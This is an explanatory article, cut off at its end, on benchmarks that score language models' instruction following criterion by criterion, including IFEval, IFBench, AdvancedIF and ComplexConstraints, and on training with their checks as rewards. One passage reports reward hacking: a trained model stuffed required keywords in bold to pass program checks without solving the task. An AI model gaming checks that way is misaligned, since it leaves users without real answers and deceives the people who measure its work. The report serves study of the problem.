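# Benchmarks for fine-grained instruction following in language models, and what training on their criteria achieves

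## How a detailed request is split into criteria and scored

Instruction following is a large language model's ability to do what a user requests, including meeting any constraints, which are limits on content, form, length, style or order. The request "Summarise this article" has hardly any constraints. "Summarise this article in under 200 words, for a ten-year-old, without naming the company" has three, and a summary can meet two of them and break the third.

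Fine-grained tests of language models score a reply on each requirement separately, whereas many other tests give the whole reply one grade. Each requirement becomes a criterion, a yes-or-no question about the reply ("Is the summary under 200 words?"). The full list of criteria for one request is its rubric, or in some papers its checklist. A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the replies, can then report how many criteria each model meets. Developers also use rubrics in training, by rewarding a model for replies that meet the criteria. Whether such training helps a model with instructions unlike the ones it practised depends partly on how its replies are scored.

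### Seven criteria for a list of hikes

An example comes from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta that introduces a benchmark of the same name. A user has been talking with a model about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States, and wants a new version of a list of trails. Human experts wrote seven criteria for the new version and checked one reply against them. (The example belongs to the data that taught a model to do such checking, which is why the verdicts are human ones.)

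| What the criterion asks | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the reply recommend 5 to 8 hikes in the Ozarks? | Yes | It has eight |
| 2. Does each section have the trail's name as a header in bold, italics and underlining? | No | The headers are only bold |
| 3. Do one to three short paragraphs about the hike follow the header? | Yes | Each hike has two |
| 4. Do the hikes run from the shortest average time to the longest? | Yes | The order is right |
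| 5. Does each section end with the time the hike takes? | Yes | Every hike has a time |
| 6. Do the times have the form "Xhrs Xmins"? | Yes | All of them do |
| 7. Have other trails replaced two that the user's previous list contained? | Yes | Both are gone |

A grade of 8 out of 10 might be fair to this reply, but it would not show a developer that the model forgot the italics and the underlining. A reply with perfect headers and the trails in the wrong order might get the same grade. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) say a main reason to use rubrics is that the verdicts show which requirements a model missed, as well as that it failed. Their own rubrics, for tasks such as business writing and scheduling, have 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, with a median of 19 in the training set, so a single grade would give very little information about which ones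 a reply met.

### Two scores from the same verdicts

The hikes reply meets six of its seven criteria, so its criterion-level score is 6/7, or 86%. Its prompt-level score is 0, because a reply gets credit at that level only if it meets every criterion.

Over a whole benchmark the two scores are averages. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, write them out for m prompts with n criteria each, where sᵢⱼ is 1 if the reply to prompt i meets criterion j and 0 if it does not:

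criterion-level score = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

prompt-level score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The second formula differs from the first only in multiplying the verdicts within a prompt instead of adding them, so a single zero makes the product zero. Papers use many names for the pair, including "instruction-level" and "prompt-level accuracy", or "constraint-level" and "task-level pass rate".

The criterion-level score depends on how finely the rubric divides the request. Criterion 2 combines three demands. If the experts had asked about bold, italics and underlining separately, the rubric would have nine criteria and the same reply would meet seven of them, or 78%. The prompt-level score would still be 0. Mehta and colleagues advise rubric writers to stop at the smallest meaningful unit, because dividing further makes the score a worse guide to quality.

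When rubrics differ in length, the overall score depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose one reply meets 6 of 7 criteria and another meets 10 of 20. Pooling all the criteria gives 16 out of 27, or 59%, while averaging the two replies' percentages gives 68%. Some rubrics also weight their criteria, so that a serious omission lowers the score more than a formatting slip.

### Why long rubrics are hard to satisfy in full

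Suppose a model meets each criterion with probability 0.95, and missing one doesn't change its chance of missing another. It then meets all seven hike criteria with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. With twenty criteria, the probability falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To meet all twenty 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each one 99.5% of the time.

A model's chance of following every instruction in a prompt is roughly its success rate per instruction, raised to the power of the number of instructions. Harada and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, prompts with ten instructions that code can check. It followed 93% of the instructions, and followed all ten on 48% of the prompts, which is about 0.93¹⁰. However, the success rate must be measured on prompts with the same number of instructions. When the researchers multiplied success rates from single-instruction prompts,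 their predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average across six models. With rates from ten-instruction prompts, the error was 2 points. Some instructions become much harder to follow alongside others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others.

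Newer models have the same problem, but with longer lists of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write short essays under a growing list of rules, where the added rules only required or banned particular words. The model satisfied every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 10, compounding would have reduced the share of essays that satisfied every rule to only about 77%. So the model must also have become less reliable on individual rules as the list grew.

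The assumption that misses are unrelated is also only approximately true. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints at a time and measured, for some 600 pairs of constraints, whether failing one went with failing the other. The average correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the failures always coincide. Strongly correlated pairs depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint on the number of sentences. Similarly, in the hikes rubric, a reply that left out the hiking times would fail both criteria 5 and 6 and make it impossible to check the order in criterion 4.

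When missed criteria cluster in the same replies, fewer replies fail, so prompt-level scores can be higher than the product rule predicts. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on rubrics with 6.8 criteria on average, and the models met 90.6% of the criteria. The product rule would put the prompt-level score near 51%, but the models' actual scores ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Clustering is probably only part of the reason, because the rubrics also vary in length and the short ones are easy to satisfy in full.

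Criterion-level and prompt-level scores measure different things, so they should not be compared directly. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then met 73.4% of the criteria on held-out prompts. On their public benchmark, the leading model in June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on about 40% of prompts. The higher figure does not mean the small model has overtaken the large one, because it is a share of criteria rather than of prompts.

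The choice of scoring method can even change how models rank. In Vasileva's test, Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% of the constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1%, but Llama met all the constraints on only 12.4% of prompts, compared with 39.4% for Gemini. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures cluster. Partial credit can also make a benchmark look nearly solved when it is not. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, the median model of 25 met every criterion in 2.3% of conversations, far below what its weighted score would suggest.

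Someone who feeds the reply into other software may need every condition to hold, which the prompt-level score measures. A developer tracking slow progress on hard prompts will learn more from the criterion-level score, which distinguishes the hikes reply from one that fails all seven criteria.

### Who checks: a program or a judge model

A program check is a short piece of code that decides whether a reply meets a constraint. Harada and colleagues reproduce one from IFEval, an early and widely used benchmark of constraints that code can check. To test a request for a set number of bullet points, the code counts the lines that begin with an asterisk or a hyphen and compares the count with the number requested. The result is the same every time, and the check takes almost no compute. A program check would work well for criterion 6 of the hikes rubric, which covers the format of the times.

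Code cannot check criterion 3, because counting the paragraphs under a header does not show whether they describe the hike. Mehta et al. complain that nonsense can pass IFEval as long as it avoids, for example, commas and the letter "c". Criteria about meaning therefore go to a judge model, a second language model that reads the reply. He et al. give their judge the conversation, the reply and the rubric, and it returns an answer to each question and one overall verdict.

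A judge model can assess tone, audience or relevance, but it can also be wrong. When Mehta and colleagues had a judge check that a poem avoided alliteration, it flagged the words "his heart", and they had to rewrite the criterion to explain what poets mean by the term.

Many benchmarks use both code and judge models to score criteria. In the rubric part of their benchmark, Xu and colleagues could check 2,044 of 10,003 criteria, about a fifth, with code, and they used judge models for the rest. The 14 models they tested met 90.6% of the rubric criteria but only 37.5% of the constraints in a separate set of tasks checked entirely by code. The gap is largely due to the constraints themselves, which include placing a keyword at an exact word position. A percentage on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to results on another, even when both report the same kind of score.

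### From verdicts to training

Developers face the same choice between the two scores when they design a reward for reinforcement learning. Each response from the model being trained, called the policy, earns a numerical reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy answers the same prompt several times, and each reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the hikes request, and the reward is the share of criteria met. If the replies meet five criteria on average, GRPO shifts the policy towards replies that meet six. If the reward is instead 1 for a perfect reply and 0 for anything else, and all eight replies get the headers wrong, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

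### What counts as transfer

A policy that has practised on a set of rubrics usually gets better at satisfying rubrics of that sort. Transfer is improvement on a test that differs from the training data in its prompts, its types of constraint, its format or its field. Studies use the word for several different steps:

- From the training prompts to new prompts from the same set. Mehta and colleagues kept back a tenth of their 1,000 prompts for this. The same experts wrote both parts, so the test shows that the policy has not merely memorised answers, and not much more.
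- From one set of instructions to another instruction-following benchmark, with other authors and often other kinds of constraint.
- From single-turn to multi-turn. The policy trains on requests that stand alone, and the test is a conversation in which an earlier message may still bind the reply, as in criterion 7 of the hikes rubric.
- From general instructions to a specialist field, for example from everyday writing tasks to questions about health.
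- From a specialist field to general instruction following. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has this design: the training uses rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and one of the later tests is IFEval.

An experiment can change several things at once between training and testing. If a policy trains on single requests and then improves on a multi-turn benchmark written by other people, both the writers and the format have changed, and we can't tell from the gain how much each change alone would have reduced it.

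Whether skills transfer from general instructions to a specialist field is a separate question from whether they transfer in the other direction. Physicians' criteria test medical knowledge, such as which symptoms call for an ambulance, that a model may still lack after learning to respect word limits and header styles. A model trained to meet those criteria may have learned medical content or a careful manner, but neither will teach it to underline a header when asked. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* includes IFEval to check that training on health does no damage elsewhere. An unchanged IFEval score is a good result for that purpose, but it is not evidence that health training improves general instruction following.

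## Benchmarks scored by a program

IFEval, which researchers at Google released in November 2023, is the most popular benchmark scored entirely by code (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*). They designed it to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and judge models, whose mistakes would distort the scores. They included only constraints that a short program can check and left out requests such as "write with a funny tone", on which readers disagree.

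### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including limits on the number of words or sentences, required and forbidden keywords, replies entirely in capitals, and replies without commas. In one prompt, the model has to say, in fewer than 487 words, who built the first artificial ice rink.

The researchers wrote each prompt by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task. Random choice can produce contradictions, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They then had the language model reword the rest, because a model being tested might otherwise do well by recognising one stock phrase. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

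Each type of constraint has its own checking function. In simplified form, two of them look like this:

```
at_most_words(reply, limit):
    return number_of_words(reply) <= limit

ends_with(reply, phrase):
    return last_characters(reply, length(phrase)) == phrase
```

If a prompt asks for an email of at most 200 words that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake", the program runs one function to check the length and another to check the ending. The reply passes at prompt level only if both return true.

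Exact matching can fail a reply that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that ends `P.S. **I do like the cake**`, where the asterisks only make the text bold. They therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. For the loose score, the program makes eight versions of the reply, by keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the constraint if any version meets it:

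```
loose(check, reply):
    for version in eight_versions(reply):
        if check(version): return true
    return false
```

Removing the first line is fair when it is only "Sure, here it is:", but it can also let a real failure pass. If the first line is part of a 203-word email, the loose check may count only 199 words and pass the email even though it is over the word limit.

In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 Small did so on 43.1% and 47.0%.

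### Near the ceiling

*Eureka* (2024), a comparison of large models, found that several leading models scored above 80% on IFEval by September 2024. A year later, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score, 95.0%, among the 64 models on LLM Stats' IFEval leaderboard, which collects reported results.

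The five best proprietary models tested by Dong and colleagues scored between 93.3% and 95.9% on IFEval, a difference of 14 prompts out of 541. With that many prompts, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about two points either way, so IFEval can no longer rank the leading models. It still separates small models, and many later studies use it to test whether training on other material also improves instruction following, although a model that starts near 95% has little room to improve.

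A model with a high score can still fail when a prompt changes slightly. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt by rewording it, adding a harmless extra constraint, or changing a detail such as the number of words. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them. This drop is weak evidence of fragility, because a model that passed each version with probability 0.959, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Their trial with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, is better evidence: changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many replies fail.

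The overall score also hides large differences between constraints. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time, it avoided commas every time but met limits on the number of sentences only 73% of the time.

### IFBench and its new constraints

High IFEval scores might mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions, or only that they have practised these 25 types. Some developers train on very similar material. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, point out that a dataset made for Tülu 3, an open model, has the same structure as IFEval. To test for this, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. They fall into seven groups:

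- **Count:** write every N-th word in French.
- **Ratio:** use two statements for every question.
- **Words:** never start two consecutive words with the same letter.
- **Sentence:** make each sentence longer than the one before by a set number of words.
- **Format:** put an emoji at the end of every sentence.
- **Copy:** repeat the words between two given positions in the prompt.
- **Custom:** complete a self-contained task, such as a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run through the alphabet.

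Some of the constraints came from language model users, who described what they had tried. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a Python function could check, and they deliberately included hard ones. They then added the constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. These requests came from conversations that WildChat's creators had not released, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code, for example, makes no sense in a summary. The benchmark has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

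The eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Much larger models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. That is plausible, but the gap alone does not prove it, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. Writing a paragraph with only one type of vowel, for example, is harder than avoiding commas, regardless of what a model has practised.

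Newer models score much higher. In May 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the IFBench team work, published results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% (Ai2, 2026). Three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of the company's index of general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training on coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following as a by-product, which would explain why a capable model can lag on IFBench.

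Ai2 said at the time that IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", saying that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. This is a little surprising, since the May scores differed by almost 30 points between developers. But the top score has hardly changed. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 was first on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%.

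### Training with program-checked rewards

A function that scores a reply can also supply a reward during training. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types for training, which they call IFTrain, and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. For most experiments, they attached these constraints to 60,000 to 100,000 ordinary requests. They trained with GRPO, sampling 16 replies per prompt and rewarding each reply with a weighted sum over the constraints it met. The training data contained no IFBench prompts.

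| Model before training | IFEval, before → after | IFBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (before its final training stage) | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

All three models improved on IFBench, by 15 to 28 points. How much of this is transfer depends on how far IFBench's constraints differ from the ones in training, and some hardly differ at all:

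| Constraint in IFTrain | Constraint in IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes, each of five or more characters |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

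Three of these four IFBench constraints belong to its "words" and "count" groups. The Tülu model's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on "words" and from 45.3% to 53.1% on "count". Its score on the "format" group rose from 35.2% to 64.3%, which is better evidence of transfer because many of that group's rules, such as the one about emojis, have no close counterpart in training.

The team then varied the training data to find out which choices mattered. These experiments are better evidence of each effect's direction than of its size on unseen constraints. The gains of 15 to 28 points came from the full training recipe.

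*Variety of constraints.* With all 29 IFTrain types in the mix, adding more of IFEval's types raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench. The researchers still conclude that a larger and more varied set helps models generalise. In another experiment, they left out one IFEval category at a time. IFEval scores fell the most without the length or keyword constraints and barely changed without those on letter case or format. The untrained model already met 94.2% of the format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so training had less room to improve format.

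Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The best result on IFBench came from training with more than one constraint per prompt.

A model trained on requests for 20 to 40 sentences did worse when asked for 1 to 20 than a model trained on requests for 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on those values alone, and often better. This experiment used only IFEval, so it tested new numbers in familiar constraints rather than new constraints.

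*Single requests and conversations.* The team also trained on conversations in which the user gets an answer and then asks for it to be rewritten under a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8% on single-turn IFBench prompts after training on a mixture of single requests and conversations, 45.9% after training on single requests alone, and 34.7% after training on conversations alone. However, the researchers report that mixing helped single-turn scores only in some cases.

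The choice of training method had a much larger effect on familiar constraints than on new ones. The team compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, using the same prompts and the same starting Tülu model for both. GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%.

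### What the reward left out

The training lowered the Tülu model's score from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares the general quality of replies. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

In one example of reward hacking, the prompt described a flower shop and asked which price cut would bring the highest profit. It also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords and six highlighted sections. The trained model wrote the keywords over and over in bold, which helped it pass the checks but did not solve the problem.

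As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model, which gives the whole reply a quality score S. If V is the reward from the program checks, the final reward is:

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V, if V is 0 or lower

The threshold of 7 is about the average quality score, so a reply that meets constraints earns a bonus if it is also better than average and loses half a point otherwise. With this reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as before training, and 86.1% on IFEval. But it scored only 30% on IFBench, so less than 5 points remained of the 19 that the Tülu model had gained. The run lasted 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for a typical run in the study, so the new reward may not be the only reason for the lower score.

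### Hundreds of instructions at once

Program checks take so little compute that a benchmark can run hundreds of them on one reply. In IFScale, a benchmark from the company Distyl AI, models write a business report that must include every keyword on a list of up to 500. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested 20 models and found that with 500 keywords, even the best model included only 68%, or about 340. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalysed 5,993 of the reports and found that the weakest model included 6.7%, or about 34.

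*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review with a new experiment, summarises the different ways the models declined as the list grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early. With 150 to 200 keywords, models missed later keywords noticeably more often than earlier ones. Near 500, the misses were spread evenly across the list.

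Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a 2026 rerun of IFScale in which models improved roughly tenfold over the previous year. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, ran the experiment itself. Eliav found much lower limits on how many rules models can follow, but the two results are compatible because IFScale measures the share of instructions followed, while Eliav measured the share of essays that satisfy every rule.

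Counting keywords is an imperfect way to measure how many instructions a model can follow, because some keywords fit a given report more easily than others. Kutomanov used a more uniform task, in which each instruction is to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 such instructions while getting 95% of the replacements right. Even for this one model and type of instruction, the limit depended on how often the instructions had to be applied, falling to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

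### How much a passed check proves

The ice-rink prompt shows the main weakness of program checks. The code counts the words in the reply, so a reply of the right length would pass even if it named the wrong builder. Mehta and colleagues object that IFEval was designed around what code can check, at the expense of what it is supposed to measure.

Zhou and Shbita tested a fake model that answers every prompt with "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A fixed string can meet some constraints by accident, such as a ban on commas or an upper limit on length, so low IFEval scores are hard to interpret. But a fixed reply could not score 95%, because it could not contain the keywords, headings and closing phrases that hundreds of different prompts require. To reach such a score with nonsense, a model would have to adapt the nonsense to each prompt. Ordinary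 training does not reward this, but training on the checks does, as the flower-shop reply shows. The objection is therefore much stronger against using program checks as a reward than against using them as a test.

Judge models can also give nonsense a high score. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) justifies using IFEval by citing an earlier experiment in which one constant, irrelevant reply earned top scores on three benchmarks that use a judge. Judges are also poor at some tasks that code does best. Kutomanov reports that in the test by Harada and colleagues, a judge model gave a score of 0.657 for prompts with ten instructions, while code gave 0.213. Many of those instructions involve counting, which is easy for a program.

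Repeatability is another advantage of code. Zhou and Shbita found that scores on ComplexBench, which uses both code and a judge, varied by up to 2% when the same judge marked identical replies again.

Program checks are sometimes wrong, as the bold postscript shows. Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous cases in IFEval and corrected them before testing their models. These errors are easier to find and fix than a judge's, because anyone can read the code and run it again.

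Coverage is a harder problem. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints in real requests have no simple check and that some of their own constraints seem contrived. Zhou and Shbita recommend using code to check properties such as format and valid syntax, and a judge with narrow, well-defined criteria to check meaning.

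## Benchmarks scored by a judge model against written criteria

When a judge model scores a benchmark, someone has to write down what the judge should check for each prompt. The benchmarks differ mostly in how these criteria are produced.

### How the method developed

FollowBench, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, adds one constraint to a request at each level. With the hikes request, for example, the first level might require only that the trails be in the Ozarks, the second would also limit the list to eight trails, and the third would also require them to be in order of length. The level at which a model begins to fail shows roughly how many constraints it can handle. Mehta and colleagues credit the benchmark with showing that models do worse as constraints become more complex.

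However, a level reflects only the number of constraints, not how hard each one is. A model might well find eight formatting rules easier to follow than one rule about rhyme. In *CFBench*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that this measure oversimplifies difficulty, and point out that FollowBench mostly combines constraints of a single type, with only 75 prompts that mix types.

InFoBench, also published in 2024 by Qin and colleagues, splits each of 500 requests into yes-or-no questions and doesn't use levels. A GPT model scores every reply criterion by criterion by answering these questions. Zhang and colleagues started from this method, and the seven questions about the hikes follow the same pattern.

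A plain list of questions does not record which ones depend on others. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier benchmarks had concentrated on types of constraint and neglected how constraints combine. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, labels the combinations. A request about hikes could contain three of them:

- **And:** several constraints apply together, such as a header in bold and italics.
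- **Chain:** one step needs the result of another, such as working out the hiking times and then sorting the trails by them.
- **Selection:** a condition decides what to do, such as suggesting a campsite if the hike takes over six hours and a café if it doesn't.

ComplexBench has 1,150 items, which Stanford AIMS's *ComplexBench* page describes as complex Chinese instructions. When a reply fails a prerequisite, the benchmark gives no credit for the criteria that depend on it. For example, if a prompt asks for a list of hikes ordered by time, a reply that gives no times earns nothing for the order, even if a judge guesses that the order is right. This rule lowers criterion-level scores but doesn't change prompt-level scores, because a reply that fails a prerequisite has already failed the prompt.

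CFBench, a set of 1,000 prompts that are also in Chinese, adds priorities. One prompt asks for an overview of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and its rubric has eight criteria. Two are primary: the reply must be about the event, and it must cover the topics the user listed, such as the cause, the aftermath and the gunman. The other six are secondary:

- numbered points and bold text
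- the cause in JSON, a data format
- an account of what happened in three sentences
- both the international and the domestic impact
- fewer than 500 words in total
- a closing poem of four lines with seven words each

Zhang and colleagues combine the verdicts, which come from GPT-4o, as follows:

priority score = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × A

P is 1 if the reply meets every primary requirement and 0 if it misses any. A is the share of secondary requirements it meets. A reply passes if its score is above 0.8, so it must meet every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones. If there are six secondary requirements, it must meet at least four.

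Suppose two replies each meet seven of the eight criteria. One leaves out the poem and passes with a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/6, or 0.92. The other leaves out the aftermath and fails with 0.5. Their criterion-level scores are identical, and both fail at prompt level, so only the priority score penalizes the missing aftermath more than the missing poem. But somebody has to set the priorities on the user's behalf, and an editor with space for 500 words would probably call the word limit primary.

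CFBench also includes some requests with contradictory requirements because Zhang and colleagues found that such requests are common in real user logs, whereas IFEval's designers removed such requests from their benchmark.

Two benchmarks from 2025 changed where the prompts come from. WildIFEval, by Lior and colleagues, has about 12,000 real user requests. A model wrote the criteria because writing them by hand would have taken too long. MultiChallenge, by Deshpande and colleagues, tests conversations. It has 273 prompts, with criteria written by people.

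Some of MultiChallenge's conversations test whether a model still follows an early instruction much later. In one that Surge AI describes, the user begins by asking for replies of no more than three sentences. Eight turns later, the user asks for complete step-by-step instructions for photographing the Milky Way, which most models would answer with a long numbered list. Other conversations test whether a model stays consistent with what it has already told the user. In one, a game developer learns from the model that Mars has the solar system's largest volcano, Olympus Mons. After fourteen more turns, the developer wants a weapon so bright that you can see it "from Olympus Mons on Venus". The model should design the weapon and correct the mistake.

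### AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF combines the features that earlier benchmarks had separately. People wrote all its prompts and criteria, and it covers both conversations and system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. He et al. released it in late 2025 with a training method called RIFL, and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

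The experts who wrote the benchmark worked through Surge AI, which supplies human-written data to AI developers. Each expert wrote a prompt and then up to 20 criteria for it, so that the criteria would match what the prompt's author had in mind. Other people reviewed the criteria over several rounds. For the conversations, the expert first chatted with a language model and then wrote a final request, and the rubric covers only the reply to that request. He et al. avoided ambiguous prompts and ones that mainly test something else, such as factual knowledge. They also kept a prompt only if a model's reply to it had failed to follow the instructions.

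The benchmark has 1,645 dialogues in three categories:

| Category | Dialogues | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Context carried through a conversation | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| System prompts | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

Each single request contains at least six instructions, which can cover tone, format, length, spelling, things to leave out, and rules that apply only under some condition. The carried-context category has several kinds of test, some with the same names as MultiChallenge's. In one example, a user rules out songs unsuitable for families and later works on a karaoke playlist, where the rule still applies. In another kind of test, the user changes the subject completely, and the model should stop using the earlier context. The system prompts set a style, a safety rule or the conditions of a particular product, such as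 a voice assistant.

He and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and reported prompt-level scores, in percent:

| Model | Single requests | Carried context | System prompts | Average | Average with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 60.9 |
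| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 | – |

He and colleagues conclude that conversations are still harder for models than single requests. Differences in rubric length complicate this comparison, because a longer rubric is harder to satisfy in full. One way to allow for length is to estimate the success rate per criterion from each score, assuming that misses are independent and every rubric has the average length for its category. For GPT-5 this gives about 98% on single requests, 97% on system prompts and 95% on carried context. Long rubrics therefore seem to explain a good part of the low scores on system prompts. They cannot explain the low scores on carried context, which has the shortest rubrics, so keeping track of a conversation does appear to be the weak point.

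Reasoning before the reply helped most when all the instructions were in one message. Across the four models that He and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, it added about 7 points on single requests, 3 or 4 on context carried over from earlier turns, and only 1 on system prompts. A model that reasons can go through a list of instructions one by one, but that may help less when the difficulty is noticing that an instruction from nine turns ago still applies.

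These results only cover models up to late 2025. Surge AI, which had a newer benchmark of its own to promote, wrote in 2026 that leading models had largely mastered the "simple, independent, and explicit constraints" in AdvancedIF, but it gave no scores to support this. The claim is plausible for the single requests, where GPT-5 had already scored 87%. It is less fair to the whole benchmark, since some of the conversations require a model to recall a relevant detail that the user has not mentioned again.

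No model is likely to reach 100%, because the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that replies had met, a perfect model would pass only about 82% of prompts with ten criteria.

### ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI designed their benchmark, ComplexConstraints, around constraints that affect one another. It has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Each prompt is a single request based on professional work.

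In one prompt, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID in the second week of a five-week shoot. The user needs a memo to the crew, a list of contacts to trace, a new shooting schedule and a formal letter to the bond company, which guarantees the film will be finished. The memo must be calm and not name the people who are ill. The contact list must include anyone who spent at least 60 minutes close to one of the four indoors. The schedule must move interior scenes to later in the week without breaking union rules on rest between shifts. The rubric has 33 criteria.

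Another prompt is a request for a weekly staff schedule for an Indian restaurant. It has only 18 criteria, but many of them matter only in combination. For instance, shifts need more front-of-house staff when someone is training a new employee, so a change to the training plan can make a correct shift wrong. A third prompt is a request for help furnishing an office for six people with £3,000. Everyone except the boss has a £500 limit, one employee has a medical need, and the desk plants do not count towards anyone's limit.

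The experts label each criterion as explicit if the user stated it, or implicit if a competent professional would understand it anyway. They also label it as objective or subjective, depending on how far the verdict is a matter of judgement. A £500 limit would be explicit and objective, while the memo's calm tone would be explicit and subjective. These labels could show whether a model fails on stated rules or on unstated ones, but outsiders may find that hard to check, because the description of the public data in Surge AI's *ComplexConstraints* lists columns for the prompt and the criteria but none for the two labels.

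### Two rules for writing criteria

The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues stop at the smallest meaningful unit, and the office budget shows why. Suppose the correct total is £2,940, and a reply gives £3,400. A writer who divides as finely as possible might produce these criteria:

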